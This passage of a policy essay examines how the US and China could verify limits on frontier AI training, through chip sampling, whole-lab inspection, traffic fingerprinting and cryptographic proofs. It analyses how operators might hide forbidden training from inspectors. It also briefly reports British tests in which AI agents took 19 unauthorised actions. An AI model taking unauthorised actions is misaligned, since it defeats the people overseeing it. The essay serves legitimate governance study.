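Missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in the 1960s because the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space sites and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections,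 and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement to the visible difference between the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman had attributed it to better spy satellites. These explanations suggest that governments could try to make forbidden AI work look different from permitted work, or find better ways to observe it.

### One cluster by day and by night

A data centre with 7,000 H100 chips draws about ten megawatts. It could answer customers' questions for sixteen hours a day and spend the other eight, overnight, training a model that a treaty forbids. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would perform about 8 × 10²² operations a night, so the training run would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on the thirteenth night.

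This data centre scores low on every test of distinguishability. The building and chips are the same by night as by day, and much of the software and staff can be too. Switching between answering customers' questions and training means loading a different program, whereas a missile base took years to build. Electricity records would help little, because if customers ask fewer questions at night, training then makes the site's demand steadier.

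AI is also highly integrated with civilian activity. A cluster may hold requests from banks, hospitals and government ministries, along with the weights of a model that was very expensive to train. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon (Uppsala University, 2026). An AI inspector may therefore have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, rather than check whether a banned substance is present.

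On these facts AI belongs in the dead zone, as Vaynman and Volpe say. Their test is whether observers can tell military from civilian use, but a treaty can draw its line elsewhere. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, applies equally to a hospital's model and a navy's. To enforce it, an inspector needs to know only whether the chips were training a model and for how long, which is easier to determine. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results to update a single set of weights, whereas chips serving customers work in small groups that answer separate requests. Inspectors could detect this difference by measuring network traffic. Such measurements would be less useful for the later stages of training, which consist largely of inference.

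Governments could also make forbidden work easier to tell from permitted work, as happened with rockets. They could require companies to train models at some sites and serve customers at others, and to adapt the customer sites so they can't do large training runs. Companies would then be unable to use those sites' idle chips for training at night. In return, AI would become more like warships and aircraft, which are widely used though easy to recognise, and which governments have often reached agreements on.

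Military work is harder to separate. If armed forces ran their AI on their own machines, inspectors could visit commercial data centres without learning much about weapons, much as chemical weapons inspectors visit chemical factories. But a treaty that exempted military machines would give a government an obvious place to train a forbidden model.

### Opening the whole laboratory

Choussat and Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2026, propose solving the detection problem by giving up most of the secrecy. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work records, code and data on how the company uses its chips. They could also walk through data centres, examine the hardware and question employees. Companies already keep most of these records, so the plan would not require new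 technology, and AI agents could help inspectors search through them.

At the cluster, inspectors could see which jobs ran at night and question the engineers who submitted them. They could also enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as limits on how long AI agents may work without supervision or on which abilities a developer may improve after the main training run.

Choussat and Khoja admit that this would make companies transparent to a rival power, but think little would change, because employees already move between companies and publish their research, insiders can be bribed or coerced, and a determined state can hack its way in. This is a reasonable point about research methods, which do spread quickly, but it is weaker as a general defence. A government that steals secrets gets them late, in pieces and at some risk, while an inspector could read them every day.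 The leading company would also give away more than it received.

How secrets learned through inspection affect an agreement's stability depends on how long both sides expect it to last. A technique for speeding up forbidden training is worth little while the agreement holds, because nobody may use it, but if the agreement collapses, the side that has learned more from its inspectors starts the next race in a better position. This is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state may prefer to exploit what it has seen.

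Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads in each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors did not read the other side's internal messages. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015 and finds that rivals who inspected each other usually looked closely at specific items, while inspectors from international bodies had access to wider areas. Whole-lab inspection would give rivals even wider access than those international inspectors had. The nearest precedent is Antarctica, where the stations have few secrets.

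In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections nearly as broad, "anytime, anywhere," to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and industrial processes.

AI companies are cautious about steps much smaller than international inspection. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are in the same country, and they would have been testing products that anyone can use. A government could force them to accept inspection, and it would probably have to, at least until an accident worried them more than their competitors did.

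Inspectors inside known companies would also miss work done elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than the subjects of earlier agreements because it needs relatively few chips. The paper recommends setting up secure channels for whistleblowers and having leaders declare publicly that secret work is a serious offence, even if a superior ordered it.

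### Showing compliance and nothing else

Negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty broke their deadlock by asking for less access. The treaty let American inspectors into only one Soviet production plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 when the two looked the same from the outside. The paper warns that no comparable instrument can yet detect a harmful AI system before it does harm, because researchers do not understand the inside of a model well enough.

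Another option is a neutral inspectorate that sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this would remove the trade-off in principle, provided both sides trusted the inspectors. The infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Hiring would also be difficult. Uppsala University estimates that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector would be strongly tempted to take a job with a company he had inspected.

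Engineers are therefore trying to build the equivalent of the missile sensor. Each tool would check one agreed claim, such as that a group of chips is "only being used for inference and not training", in the words of *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm with an interest in such tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data sealed while processing it, as highly promising for this purpose. It also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

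*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's cables instead of its chips. Devices on every cable into or out of the cluster would calculate a hash of the data passing through, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a sealed facility that checks it against the rules. The aim is that a secretly trained model could not leave through those cables without the auditor being able to ask about it. Neither country would have to trust a processor made by the other.

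*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines a design in which confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The system could in principle be added to existing chips using off-the-shelf parts. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that the devices were correctly installed and nobody had tampered with them.

Such tools could be useful even if they revealed very little. Suppose an inspector can choose an hour of one chip's work at random and learn only whether it was permitted. If the cluster spends a third of its time on forbidden training, the chance that ten checks would all miss it is less than 2 per cent. An operator who used only 70 of the cluster's 7,000 chips would be harder to catch on any given day, but those chips would need more than 400 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With two checks a day over that period, the chance of never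 finding the forbidden work would be about 1 in 4,000. The inspector would have examined about 800 chip-hours out of about 70 million.

This calculation assumes that the sample covers every hour of every chip and that each check is correct, both of which are hard to guarantee. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the burden of proving a negative among the main challenges. A company can easily show that it trained a permitted model, but to show that it trained no other, it must account for all of its chips all of the time.

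| Method | What the rival would learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count and examine hardware | Number, type and condition of the chips | Usable now, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Whole-lab inspection | Most of what the company knows | No new technology needed, only consent |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether sampled data followed the rules | Designed; a demonstration device still to be built |
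| Confidential computing and cryptographic proofs | Whether an agreed claim is true | Under development for use between rival states |

The first row follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which also reports that the most demanding level of auditing, with continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is far less than the price of one large data centre, but a demonstration device would still be far from equipment that two hostile governments would both rely on.

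*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommended developing privacy-preserving methods in advance and starting with an incomplete system that governments could quickly extend. It predicted that, with this preparation, checking large-scale AI development would pose no worse problems than nuclear negotiators had managed. Most progress since then has been in designs. If governments wanted an agreement next month, they would have to use human inspectors and accept that some secrets would leak. They could limit inspectors to a few sites at first and replace them with devices as those proved reliable.

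### What China has said

Chatham House says that China "cannot accept" verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. If so, whole-lab inspection is not feasible for now. The objection applies less to verification tools that would keep weights and training data inside the lab, and that is much of the reason for developing them.

Official Chinese statements are more favorable to the general idea of control, but vague about inspection. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that measures to prevent loss of control should be constantly improved, and called for laws and "technological monitoring". MIRI wants a treaty and chose quotations that support its case. Xi did not say who would do the monitoring, and a government can monitor its own companies without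 admitting foreign inspectors. He also wanted a global framework based on consensus, which would presumably let China block any inspection rule it disliked.

Chinese scholars have gone further. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an article from Tsinghua University, argues for evidence of safety rather than assurances, after British tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers that includes Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, sets out ways the two countries could check each other's commitments. It describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for joint research and testing. None of this commits the Chinese government, but it suggests that Chinese experts can discuss verification openly with foreigners.

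China also admits international inspectors to industrial plants that have trade secrets, as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors work for an international organisation, under agreed limits on what they may see. China might find a similar arrangement for AI easier to accept than American officials reading a company's messages.

The United States is reluctant too. Chatham House thinks it has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies. The dialogue on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 began with a safer subject, because neither government has to open its laboratories to cooperate against terrorists. AI Safety in China reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue's purpose as keeping powerful models from non-state actors, while the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a need to "check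 brakes before setting off".

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures as well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could damage the talks. A joint test on a small cluster, with an old model and no customer data, would be a modest first step. It would let each side look for flaws in the equipment before trusting it with anything valuable.
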